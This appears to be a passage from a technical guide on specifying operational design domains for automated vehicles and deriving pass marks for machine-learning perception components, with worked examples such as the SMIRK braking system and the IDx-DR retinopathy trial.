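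Even specifications can contain unit errors. One of Khastgir's sample definitions allows curves with a radius of curvature below "1/500 m", which literally means a radius under two millimetres. The intended limit is presumably a curvature of 1/500 per metre, which allows bends with a radius of at least 500 metres. A road engineer would correct this without noticing, but a computer applying the definition literally would reject every road.

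### What a broad attribute includes

ISO lets authors choose how much detail to give, but an author who chooses a high-level attribute must ensure that all its predefined sub-attributes are within the ODD, even if the definition never mentions them. An ODD that lists only "rainfall" therefore covers everything from drizzle to cloudburst. If the system can handle only light rain, the author has to use a lower-level attribute and give the 2.5 mm/h limit.

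The same rule applies to road works. Temporary structures are a category directly beneath scenery, alongside junctions and the drivable area, and Khastgir's list of them includes construction detours, road works and refuse collection. An author who claims "all scenery elements" therefore also claims coned-off lanes and bin lorries, and should have evidence that the vehicle copes with them. Claiming only "minor roads" does not cover road works, because they are on a different branch of the tree, even though the town's road works are on minor roads.

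ISO has a separate rule for zones, such as a fenced-off area on a map. Everything inside a listed zone is part of the ODD unless the author explicitly excludes it, so a shorter definition usually leaves the author with more to prove. Under this rule, a map like the one in Waymo's California statement would put every flooded underpass and dead traffic light within its edges in the ODD. Waymo wrote its statement for a different regime, so the rule doesn't bind it, but a buyer could reasonably ask any supplier to accept this reading.

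### Restrictive and permissive definitions

Attributes that the author didn't list at any level are outside the ODD in a restrictive definition and inside it in a permissive one. ASAM illustrates the difference with a blank definition. In restrictive mode it describes a system that works nowhere, and in permissive mode it describes one that works in every condition the taxonomy contains.

Suppose the shuttle's definition covers roads, rain, light and traffic but omits temporary structures. One word at the top of the file, setting the mode to restrictive or permissive, would then determine whether road works are inside the ODD. In restrictive mode they are outside, and the test team has to show that the shuttle recognises cones and stops safely. In permissive mode they are inside, and the team has to show that the shuttle can drive past them, perhaps on the wrong side of the road with a worker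 waving it through.

ASAM's concept paper recommends restrictive mode as the overall setting. It cites a UK scenario-catalogue project, which argued from SAE's phrase "specifically designed to function" that engineers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for a feature they did not foresee. Permissive mode is more convenient for a very broad ODD, where listing everything would take pages, but omissions can make the ODD absurdly broad. For example, a permissive definition that doesn't mention lane width covers lanes 1.5 metres wide, which few cars could fit into. ASAM therefore advises authors to give numerical limits in either mode.

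A permissive ODD can also grow without anyone editing it. In ASAM's example, the taxonomy's rainfall categories stop at thunderstorms until someone adds "cloudburst". Every permissive definition that does not mention cloudbursts then includes them, though nobody has tested a vehicle in one. Anyone using permissive mode should at least record the taxonomy version the definition uses.

Restrictive mode gives less protection than it seems to, because under ISO's rule, listing an attribute also includes its sub-attributes. A restrictive definition that lists "rainfall" without a limit therefore includes cloudbursts, provided the taxonomy had a category for them when the author wrote the definition.

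### The shuttle's definition and three situations

Here is one possible definition of "urban roads by day in light rain". The layout is invented but resembles YAML, a common text format for structured data.

```yaml
mode: restrictive

include:
  scenery:
    road_type: [distributor, minor]
    speed_limit_mph: {max: 25}
    junctions: all
    surface: [dry, wet]
  environment:
    rain_mm_per_h: {min: 0, below: 2.5, average_over_s: 60}
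    ambient_light_lux: {above: 2000}
    mobile_signal: [4G, 5G]
  dynamic:
    traffic: [cars, buses, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians, parked_vehicles]
    own_speed_mph: {max: 25}

exclude:
  junctions: [large_roundabout]

rules:
  - when: rain_mm_per_h > 0
    require: own_speed_mph <= 15
```

Several lines record decisions that the phrase left open. The minimum rainfall of zero means the shuttle may also run in dry weather, which the manufacturer surely intended but didn't write. "Junctions: all" includes every junction type in the taxonomy, so the engineer has to exclude large roundabouts explicitly. Fog is excluded because the definition is in restrictive mode and doesn't list it.

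The engineer included the word "wet" because of the contradiction check. If they had listed light rain but only a dry surface, the shuttle could have operated in rain but not on wet roads, so it would have had to pull over shortly after every shower began. In permissive mode, leaving out the surface altogether would have allowed icy and flooded roads as well as wet ones.

The last rule makes one attribute depend on another. ISO requires authors to define such dependencies, and gives the example of a system limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Speed is unusual among ODD attributes because the vehicle controls it. If a shower starts while the shuttle is doing 20 mph, the shuttle is outside its ODD until it slows to 15 mph.

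Now the test engineer can try the definition on some concrete situations:

| Situation | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. on a wet minor road with a 25 mph limit, 4G signal, cars and pedestrians about, 1.8 mm/h of rain, 9,000 lux, shuttle at 14 mph | Inside | Inside |
| The same road, rain and speed at half past three on a December afternoon, 700 lux | Outside | Outside |
| The 11 a.m. situation again, but workers have coned off one lane | Outside | Inside |

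The December result will annoy the town, because the sun hasn't set and patients are still leaving the clinics. The result follows from the 2,000 lux boundary, which the engineer took from a published specification, not from data on the shuttle's cameras. If the cameras work well at 700 lux, the manufacturer can show the evidence and lower the boundary. Under the original phrase, the town and the manufacturer could have disagreed about whether it was still day.

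### What software can check

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its standard for machine-readable ODDs, on 3 April 2025. The standard consists of a data model and instructions for writing an ODD in YAML, a spreadsheet or ASAM's scenario language, and for translating between these forms. It also covers target and current operational domains, so the town and the manufacturer could write their descriptions in the same format. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen's Andreas Richter described the standard's implementation at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility business, during ASAM's 2026 technical seminar.

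A format lets other software do the checking. The uses ASAM describes in its concept paper include deciding whether a scenario is inside an ODD, finding contradictory statements, and comparing what a vehicle can handle with the conditions in a city. In its example, the city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle can handle only medium traffic and none of the other three, so it is not allowed to drive itself there.

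The two top speeds in the example describe different things. The city's file gives 60 km/h for the traffic that a vehicle will meet, while the vehicle's file gives 50 km/h as its own maximum. ASAM explains that this difference is acceptable as long as the vehicle can cope with faster traffic around it. A program that only compared the two numbers would wrongly report another mismatch, and with different numbers it could miss a real problem.

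*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses ISO's taxonomy as a set of templates in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for writing and checking configuration files. A user fills in the templates to create a particular ODD. Pkl then checks that the user has supplied every value that has no default, and that each value has the right type and falls within its permitted range or list of options. When the researchers entered a lane speed limit of 31 in a template that allowed at most 30, Pkl returned an error that identified the broken rule and the line of the file, and did not produce the ODD. Once a definition passes, Pkl can export it to other formats, from which a separate tool draws a tree diagram for human reviewers.

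The researchers judged their approach against eight criteria of their own and found it met five fully and three partly. Its weaknesses include Pkl's lack of built-in version management and the careful manual work needed to link each parameter to its meaning in ISO's taxonomy. They supported only restrictive definitions and left the comparison of two ODDs to future work.

Defaults weaken the restrictive approach, though. The template sets lane width to 2.7 unless the user changes it, so an author who doesn't consider lane width still makes a claim about it. Skoglund and colleagues advise setting safety-critical parameters explicitly, and their template has no default for the direction of travel, so the author must choose left or right. The published excerpt also gives the speed limit without a unit. A Swedish engineer would probably read 30 as kilometres per hour and a British one as miles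 per hour, and the value would pass Pkl's checks in either case.

Type and range checks cannot detect a well-formed value that differs from the intended one. ASAM's concept paper defines "too cold" in two candidate notations, as below 20°C in one and below −20°C in the other, and both are valid code. The shuttle's wet-road contradiction would also go undetected unless somebody had added a rule that rain makes roads wet. A person has to think of such a rule before software can apply it to thousands of combinations.

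### From an aircraft's mission to an image

The shuttle's definition describes conditions on the street, but its ML component receives images, which aren't labelled with measurements such as "1.8 mm/h". Aviation engineers deal with this by defining conditions at more than one level. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers start from a concept of operations, the aviation counterpart of the use-case narrative. From this they derive an operational domain for the whole AI-based system, and then an ODD for the ML component. "ODD" thus refers to a lower level in aviation than in road transport, so ODDs in documents from the two fields may not be directly comparable.

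EASA set out this approach in concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. In November 2025 it published for public comment its first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Industry groups have also been writing a process standard, ED-324/ARP 6983, that uses a similar chain.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a ground-based system that detects drones near sensitive sites, built following the EASA guidance and an interim version of that standard. A radar finds objects and a camera confirms what they are. The system must detect anything at least half a metre across at distances of up to 800 metres.

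Domain experts supplied operational scenarios, which the team organised under ISO's three branches. In one scenario, the system stands among buildings less than 15 metres high at 2 p.m. on a clear winter day in Europe. A drone 50 centimetres wide approaches from the left at one metre per second, 450 metres away, with the sun visible on the same side. The team extracted the system's limits from the whole set of scenarios: drones with two or four rotors, measuring 0.5 to 1 metre, in urban, suburban or rural areas, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in sunny to slightly cloudy light.

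The team then worked out how these conditions appear in the camera's images. The component's ODD specifies the size of objects in pixels, a range for the average brightness of the image, and a measure of how fine the background texture is. It also requires objects to be equally likely to appear anywhere in the picture. The experts' scenarios describe a drone's position in the sky but not in the frame, which matters only to an image-processing model. When the team checked its original dataset against this requirement, it found that 70% of the objects were in a narrow area in the middle. This bias mattered because the team chose not to rely on the radar's aim, even though the radar would normally point the camera at the object.

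A statement about how often something occurs applies to a set of images, unlike the yes-or-no limits in the shuttle's definition. It can't be checked on a single image the way darkness can. The component's ODD therefore describes a dataset as well as a set of conditions, which makes it more useful to whoever collects the data and harder to apply to one input during operation.

Belcaid and colleagues specify objects of 20 to 400 px², with 95% of them no larger than 100 px². They then report that the dataset complies because almost 95% of the bounding boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 px². They probably meant side length in both places, but a supplier who took the specification literally would collect images in which the drones appear far smaller.

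The team kept some rare cases as edge cases that training and testing must cover, such as a drone painted green to blend in with grass. It classed others as outliers to remove from the ODD. For example, a distant aeroplane or helicopter can look like a drone, so the team proposes forbidding installation near airports. This is a sensible use of a domain boundary, but it works only if whoever chooses the site has read the restriction. The claim that the scenarios cover all the necessary conditions rests on the experts' judgement, and the team lists a more complete ODD as future work.

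### Correlated conditions, missing sensors and farms

The drone system's limits on time and light, which look reasonable separately, together include a sunny sky at 10 p.m. in January, which doesn't occur anywhere in Europe. An engineer who treated the two attributes as independent would count this combination as a gap in the data and might spend money trying to fill it.

The opposite mistake, defining an ODD that covers too much, is more dangerous. An ODD written as a list of separate ranges includes every combination of values within them, even all the extremes at once. Khastgir reproduces the ODD of the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. That ODD allowed wind of up to 15 m/s, rain of up to 10 mm/h, and driving at night. Read literally, it covers a near gale with heavy rain in the dark. A team could test each attribute up to its limit and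 never test that combination. Khastgir warns developers to consider the combined effect of weather attributes. Conditional rules can exclude the worst combinations, but 30 attributes form 435 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

Khastgir notes that a checklist may fail to capture a dependency such as "motorways, but not in rain", whereas text can. In the Capri example, however, the checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", and the text version omits the depth limit.

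Other boundaries are precisely defined but hard to measure on the road. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see through it, because direct measurement is difficult and the harm may come from snow building up on surfaces. Visibility is also a problematic measure of fog, because it is based on human eyesight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Radar and many laser scanners use other wavelengths. ISO requires the driving system or a dispatcher to be able to compare current conditions with the ODD, but does not cover monitoring requirements for individual attributes. The shuttle has no rain gauge, so its manufacturer would have to estimate the 2.5 mm/h boundary from the camera, a rain sensor on the windscreen or a weather service. Any error in the estimate would shift the actual boundary.

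An existing taxonomy may also not suit the machine being tested. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, looked for an existing framework for farm machinery and found none that met all its needs. A towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide. Farm machines usually travel at 20 km/h or less, so they can stop within a short distance. The biggest difference is that farm machines drive in order to do other work, and that work changes their surroundings. A combine harvester, for example, turns standing rye into stubble.

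ISO's branches cover scenery whose state changes, such as the opening bridge, but not a vehicle whose purpose is to change the scenery. Felske and colleagues therefore add a category for the agricultural process. Its attributes can have a starting value, a trigger and an end value, so an author can describe crop that becomes stubble once the harvester has passed. They also extend the environmental branch to cover disturbances caused by the work, such as dust. An engineer who used the road taxonomy might list dust as weather and miss that the machine's own work can obscure its cameras' view.

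Felske and colleagues' framework includes a check that road engineers could also use. The developer starts from a use case, such as tilling a wheat stubble field, and derives both an ODD and a set of scenarios from it. The developer then compares the two, corrects any gaps in either, and repeats the process until the ODD stops changing. This should catch a scenario that needs a condition the ODD lacks. The researchers demonstrate the check on constructed examples, so its value on a working farm is still uncertain. It can also miss hazards left out of the use case, because both the ODD and the scenarios are derived from it. If nobody mentions that deer leave their fawns in long grass before mowing, for example, both can omit the fawns and still match.

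## Setting pass marks for the machine-learning component

The improved shuttle's written definition permits driving along a wet minor road in 1.8 mm/h of rain, but it doesn't specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss there. Someone has to set that limit, and the right one depends on what happens after a miss. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians might be good enough in a car with an attentive driver but far too poor in a shuttle with no driver.

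### From a hazard to a number

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a single ML component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) sets out its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) reports that engineers have since applied it in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace.

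Safety engineers first work out how the whole vehicle could hurt someone, write system safety requirements to prevent it, and state how much risk is tolerable. They also describe the vehicle's operating environment (its ODD) and the other parts of the system. From this they decide what the ML component has to achieve. In one AMLAS example, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. The requirement includes no ML metric, so it could apply to any technology that did the same job.

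How strict the component's requirement must be depends on what else could catch its mistakes. If a radar can trigger the brakes by itself, or a driver is watching the road, the camera's detector can have a weaker requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that human backup has its own problems, such as people trusting the automation too much.

Next, the engineers translate the allocated requirement into ML terms. Performance requirements set a threshold for a measurable quantity. The AMLAS examples include locating a feature to within five pixels and identifying the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements require the component to maintain that performance as conditions vary, for instance across the range of lighting in the ODD or across different human poses.

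Accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some are more dangerous than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph and reading it as 70 mph each count as one error, but only the second is likely to kill anyone. A useless detector can also meet a single threshold. For example, a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one. Engineers therefore need limits on both misses and false alarms.

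Finally, the engineers validate the requirements, which means checking that a component that met them would make the vehicle safe enough. Domain experts can review the documents, and engineers can simulate how a system that meets the requirements behaves in a set of scenarios. Validation is different from testing whether a particular model meets the requirements, and engineers can easily do one and believe they have done both.

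### SMIRK's domain, hazards and requirements

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it with Swedish industrial partners to apply the whole of AMLAS and publish the result, including the code, the data and the safety case (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022).

SMIRK assists a driver, who otherwise controls the car. Its radar tracks objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then tries to reject false alarms, mainly with a second network that looks for images unlike the training data. If the object still appears to be a pedestrian, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

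The team chose a very narrow ODD so it could finish a complete safety case. SMIRK works on single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, at up to 70 km/h, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

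The team wrote six performance requirements, which apply once the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres, or one per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
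- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

Some of these numbers follow from the ODD. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so an 80-metre range is about right for a pedestrian standing in the road. The limit on false positives is 70 times tighter than the limit on misses, which makes sense because a driver can make up for a miss. Borg and colleagues don't derive this ratio from their hazard analysis, but it is consistent with it. The 7% limit on misses is therefore unsuitable for the town's shuttle, which has no driver.

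The four robustness requirements set the same performance level for every situation in the ODD and for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose. SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

The team then wrote data requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The images had to show a road from the car's viewpoint, with pedestrians at every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. Some pedestrians had to be partly out of view. The labelled box around each person could be at most 10% larger than necessary, and the data had to be fair across genders and ages. To meet these requirements, the team ran 616 simulated scenarios with each of eight human figures, plus 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

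### SMIRK's results

Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had not used. The detector's results for four of the requirements, with and without the safety cage's anomaly check, were:

| Requirement | Pass mark | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
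| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four requirements as written. The detector alone produces too many false positives, and with the anomaly check it fails the five-image rule. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK passes, because their results use a limit of 3% instead of 1% for the five-image rule. SMIRK met the other two requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in system tests took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

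The team calculated the 96.1% by dividing the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% on this test set, and could have missed the pass mark if the set had contained more images of empty roads. Within 80 metres, the detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians on its own and 98.0% with the anomaly check.

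"False positive" also has an unusual meaning here. The team counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area they covered. A box around only part of a pedestrian could therefore count as a false positive, even though braking for that person would be right. With the anomaly check on, all the remaining false positives within 80 metres were of this kind, and most involved distant children.

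The robustness requirements call for results by subgroup. The percentages below are the share of pedestrians found at all distances, including those beyond 80 metres:

| Group | Images | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69,292 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Women | 69,291 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 69,301 | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Running | 58,267 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 149,617 | 97.6% | 96.5% |
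| Touching the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group for the detector, but most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where a child is only a few pixels tall and the pass marks don't apply. Closer to the car, the detector with the anomaly check found 99.4% of children.

The result for men is more worrying. The anomaly check removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, always within 50 metres. Men accounted for 2,546 of these rejections. The only man in the verification set is a construction worker, and he was probably rejected because his work clothes differed from those in the training images, which showed two men in casual and business clothes and a woman in business casual. He appears within 50 metres in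 roughly 29,000 images, so SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of them. That exceeds the 7% limit, but the overall figure is 3.2% because it averages his results with those for the woman and the child.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the 7% applies to each group or only to the total, and the performance requirement doesn't specify. The robustness requirement that SMIRK identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance" suggests that it applies to each group. The town has road works, so it would want the 7% to apply to each group.

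Each of these groups also contains only one computer-generated figure. The results for "women" come from one woman in business clothes walking through many scenarios, so they can't show how SMIRK handles women in general. The number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The number of independent cases a test needs is a separate calculation.

Performance is weakest for people at the edge of the picture, though the sample is small. These people were entering or leaving the camera's view, as a pedestrian stepping out close to the car would be. The detector alone missed 165 of them, the same as the number of pedestrians it missed within 50 metres, so the pedestrians it missed at that range were probably all at the edge.

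In the last stage, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. But meeting the ML component's pass mark can't prevent a collision when the car has no room to stop, and the car still hit two pedestrians in the original 25 scenarios. One was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit that person at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both tests counted as passes because the safety requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, which SMIRK did.

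### Testing the five-image rule

A single missed image usually does little harm. SMIRK's camera takes ten images per second, so one miss delays braking by a tenth of a second, or about two metres at 70 km/h. Several misses in a row are much more dangerous, and the five-image rule is meant to limit them.

The rule doesn't fit well with the 93% and 7% figures. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images. The probability of more than one miss in five images is then

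1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

With *p* = 7%, this comes to about 4.2%, or four times the 1% allowed. To meet the rule, the detector would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of pedestrians per image. A detector that only just reached 93% would therefore fail the five-image rule, unless its misses occurred together less often than chance would predict.

Real misses tend to cluster because consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever causes a miss in one is likely to cause a miss in the next. On the verification data, the detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of sequences would have contained more than one. In fact 0.13% did, about 70 times as many. With the anomaly check, the detector missed 2.0% of pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, 0.4% of sequences would have failed, but 2.3% did.

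When misses come in long runs, the share of failed sequences is at least as large as the share of missed images, so the detector would need a miss rate below 1% to meet the rule. SMIRK's design makes long runs more likely, because once the safety cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. This policy prevents ghost braking for a cone that briefly resembles a person, but it also means one wrong rejection of a construction worker can last until the car reaches him.

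### Where the 93% came from

Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Hawkins and colleagues state that their examples are only for clarification, and this one does not connect the figure with an acceptable number of injuries. The SMIRK team recognised that the figure needed support and checked it empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in the system tests.

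Those tests show that SMIRK's actual detector works in the chosen scenarios, but not that 93% is enough, because the detector was much better than that. To validate the pass mark, the team would have had to degrade the detector until it found only 93% of pedestrians, with its misses grouped in realistic runs, and then check whether the car still braked in time. This is close to validation through simulation as AMLAS describes it, and it would take fairly little effort in a simulator.

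Hawkins and colleagues list better sources for a criterion: an existing system, an existing standard, or the judgement of people who know the setting well, including its users. Two other possible sources are human performance, which is a special case of an existing system, and a risk budget, which divides a tolerable accident rate among the parts of the system.

If there is an existing system, it is the most convenient source of a pass mark. Its performance is known, people already accept its risks, and the rule that a replacement must be no worse is easy to explain. But the comparison holds only if the old and new systems work in similar conditions. The town's current minibus has a driver who sees fog, hears sirens and recognises regular passengers, so there is no existing pedestrian detector to compare with the shuttle's. An old system can also be a poor standard, and "no worse than before"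 gives no reason to improve on it.

### Stop signs and the competent driver

Human performance is an appealing standard for driving, and Paterson and colleagues use it in an example about stop signs. They first ask how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing that figure by the number of signs along those miles gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the engineers work out how many of those frames the detector must get right for the car to stop comfortably.

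The example sets three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the car is within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The reasoning is clear, but readers can't recalculate the 95% because the example doesn't give the number of signs a driver misses or the number on the road. The requirements also depend heavily on the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces one non-existent sign every ten seconds on average, so the decision software must ignore nearly all such reports.

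A pass mark based on a competent human driver is also hard to set because nobody measures human drivers frame by frame. Accident statistics reflect the whole driver, including attention, judgement and braking, so they don't show how well the driver saw. Drivers vary in skill, so "competent" needs a definition. And a machine with the same overall error rate as a human driver may fail in cases that no person would find difficult, which the public may reasonably dislike.

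Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses the same stop signs to show how to apply an ISO specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The specification requires developers to justify their safety requirements, give each test case a pass/fail criterion, and report any part of the input space where the component falls short. The requirements that Hawkins lists don't include a numerical threshold, so for now developers have to get one from somewhere else. A standard threshold would give every manufacturer the same target and make approval more predictable, but one that suited every vehicle and every ODD would be hard to find and could go out of date quickly.

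The limit on false detections changes meaning between the two versions of the example. Paterson and colleagues limit them to less than 1% of frames. Hawkins writes that, when there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but the literal wording permits false detections in up to 99% of them.

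Both versions combine the three requirements into one ML metric, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. A detector that reports signs more readily finds more of them but usually makes more false reports. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the average of that area across the types of sign.

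Hawkins notes that developers must show that an average precision of 0.90 is high enough to satisfy the original requirements, but reaching that score does not guarantee that a detector meets them. A detector that never makes a false report but finds at most 90% of stop signs, at any confidence threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It would pass, although the original requirement was to find stop signs in 95% of frames. Developers who use a combined metric should therefore keep the separate limits too.

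To meet the robustness requirement, the detector must score at least 0.90 at several levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Fog is the hardest condition for the example's camera, and Hawkins wants the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent driver. As evidence, he presents a graph in which the detector's score stays above 0.90 as software adds haze to the images, up to a haze level of 0.5. The graph doesn't show whether the detector is as good as a competent driver, because the example includes no measurements of drivers in fog and the haze level isn't a measure of visibility in metres.

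When a component fails, Hawkins proposes that the developers could go back to the system's safety engineers and agree to operate only up to a certain level of fog. This would shrink the ODD without changing the pass mark. The town would have more morning trips cancelled, but that is better than discovering the detector's limits with patients on board.

The data for this example came from German roads, although the car is for use in Britain. The team added synthetic rain because there were too few rainy images. They also removed signs that don't exist in Britain, but this didn't supply the missing British ones. One data requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations, but the team merged several rare wildlife warnings into a single class. This balances the dataset but leaves the detector unable to tell those warnings apart.

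### A risk budget for lane keeping

A risk budget should be the most defensible source of pass marks, because every number follows from a tolerable rate of harm. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try this in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* for a function that keeps a car in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second (about 70 mph).

They require the car to stay within a safe area of the road with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one failure in 100 million hours. They allot about half of this probability to the perception system. Its estimate of the car's sideways position may be off by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. To find a pass mark for the lane detector, they then ask how likely it can be to make an error in a single frame if the probability of 143 consecutive errors must stay below 6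 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The required accuracy depends almost entirely on how errors cluster. If frames failed independently, the detector could be wrong in 86% of them, because the chance of 143 errors in a row (0.86^143) would be tiny. No engineer would accept such a detector. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead assume that errors become more likely as they persist, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and conclude that the detector can be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3%.

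The 2.7% figure can be reproduced by multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, but by the 76th frame the "probability" exceeds 1. Capping it at 1 changes the answer to about 24%. The same risk budget can therefore give a permitted error rate of 2.7%, 24% or 86%, and only data on how long the detector's errors last could show which is closest to the truth.

In the end, the researchers set the required accuracy at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors as their own model does. They say they balanced the 97.3% against other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests, but they don't show the calculation. They still use the stricter 2.7% error rate to derive thresholds of 91.0% for recall and 99.5% for precision. The same derivation includes a limit on frames in which the detector reports no lane, which matches the limit obtained by assuming that frames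 are independent.

The researchers also get the units wrong. They require the mean squared error of the lane position to be less than 0.66 metres, but a squared error is in square metres. If they meant 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be as large as 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres they started with.

These problems are visible because Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote down each step, though they leave the full derivation to later work. A reader who disagrees with the 88.9% can point to the step where it departs from the risk budget, but can't do the same with SMIRK's 93%, which has no steps to check.

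The study also distinguishes errors that are partly random from errors that happen every time. If a certain kind of worn road marking always fools the detector, the probability of failure on that road is 1, whatever the average accuracy. The researchers argue that developers must remove such errors and can't include them in an error budget. To find them, they divide the ODD into smaller domains, starting with sunny weather and then adding rain and other conditions, and apply the performance requirements in each one. SMIRK's construction worker illustrates the need for these separate checks.

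### Pass marks for the first autonomous retinopathy test

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician reviewing the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to the authorisation.

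The intended use was for healthcare providers to detect "more than mild" retinopathy automatically in adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of it. Nearly every part of this statement shaped the trial's design. Participants had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. They came to ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and nobody corrected the system's results.

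The "more than mild" threshold came from the treatment guidelines. Under those guidelines, people with no retinopathy or a mild form should have another examination in a year, while those with anything worse need to see a specialist sooner. The system's two results match these actions. It either refers the patient to an eye care professional or recommends another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

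A false negative sends someone with a treatable disease home for a year, so Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system detects, as the measure of safety. A false positive lowers specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears. It leads to an unnecessary specialist appointment but not to unnecessary treatment, because the specialist checks the result. The pass marks, which the company discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

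The trial enrolled 900 people, some recruited specifically to increase the number with the disease. A specialist reading centre graded wider-angle, higher-quality photographs of the same eyes, taken by expert photographers. Of the participants, 819 had both a grading and a result from the AI system. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

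Both estimates were above the pass marks, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial doesn't establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that the AI system was wrong about 40 participants with no completed grading, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. They write that even this result would rule out the "inferiority hypotheses" they had specified in advance, so the formal test must have used a lower threshold than 85%. Anyone who cites a pass mark should state whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval has to exceed it.

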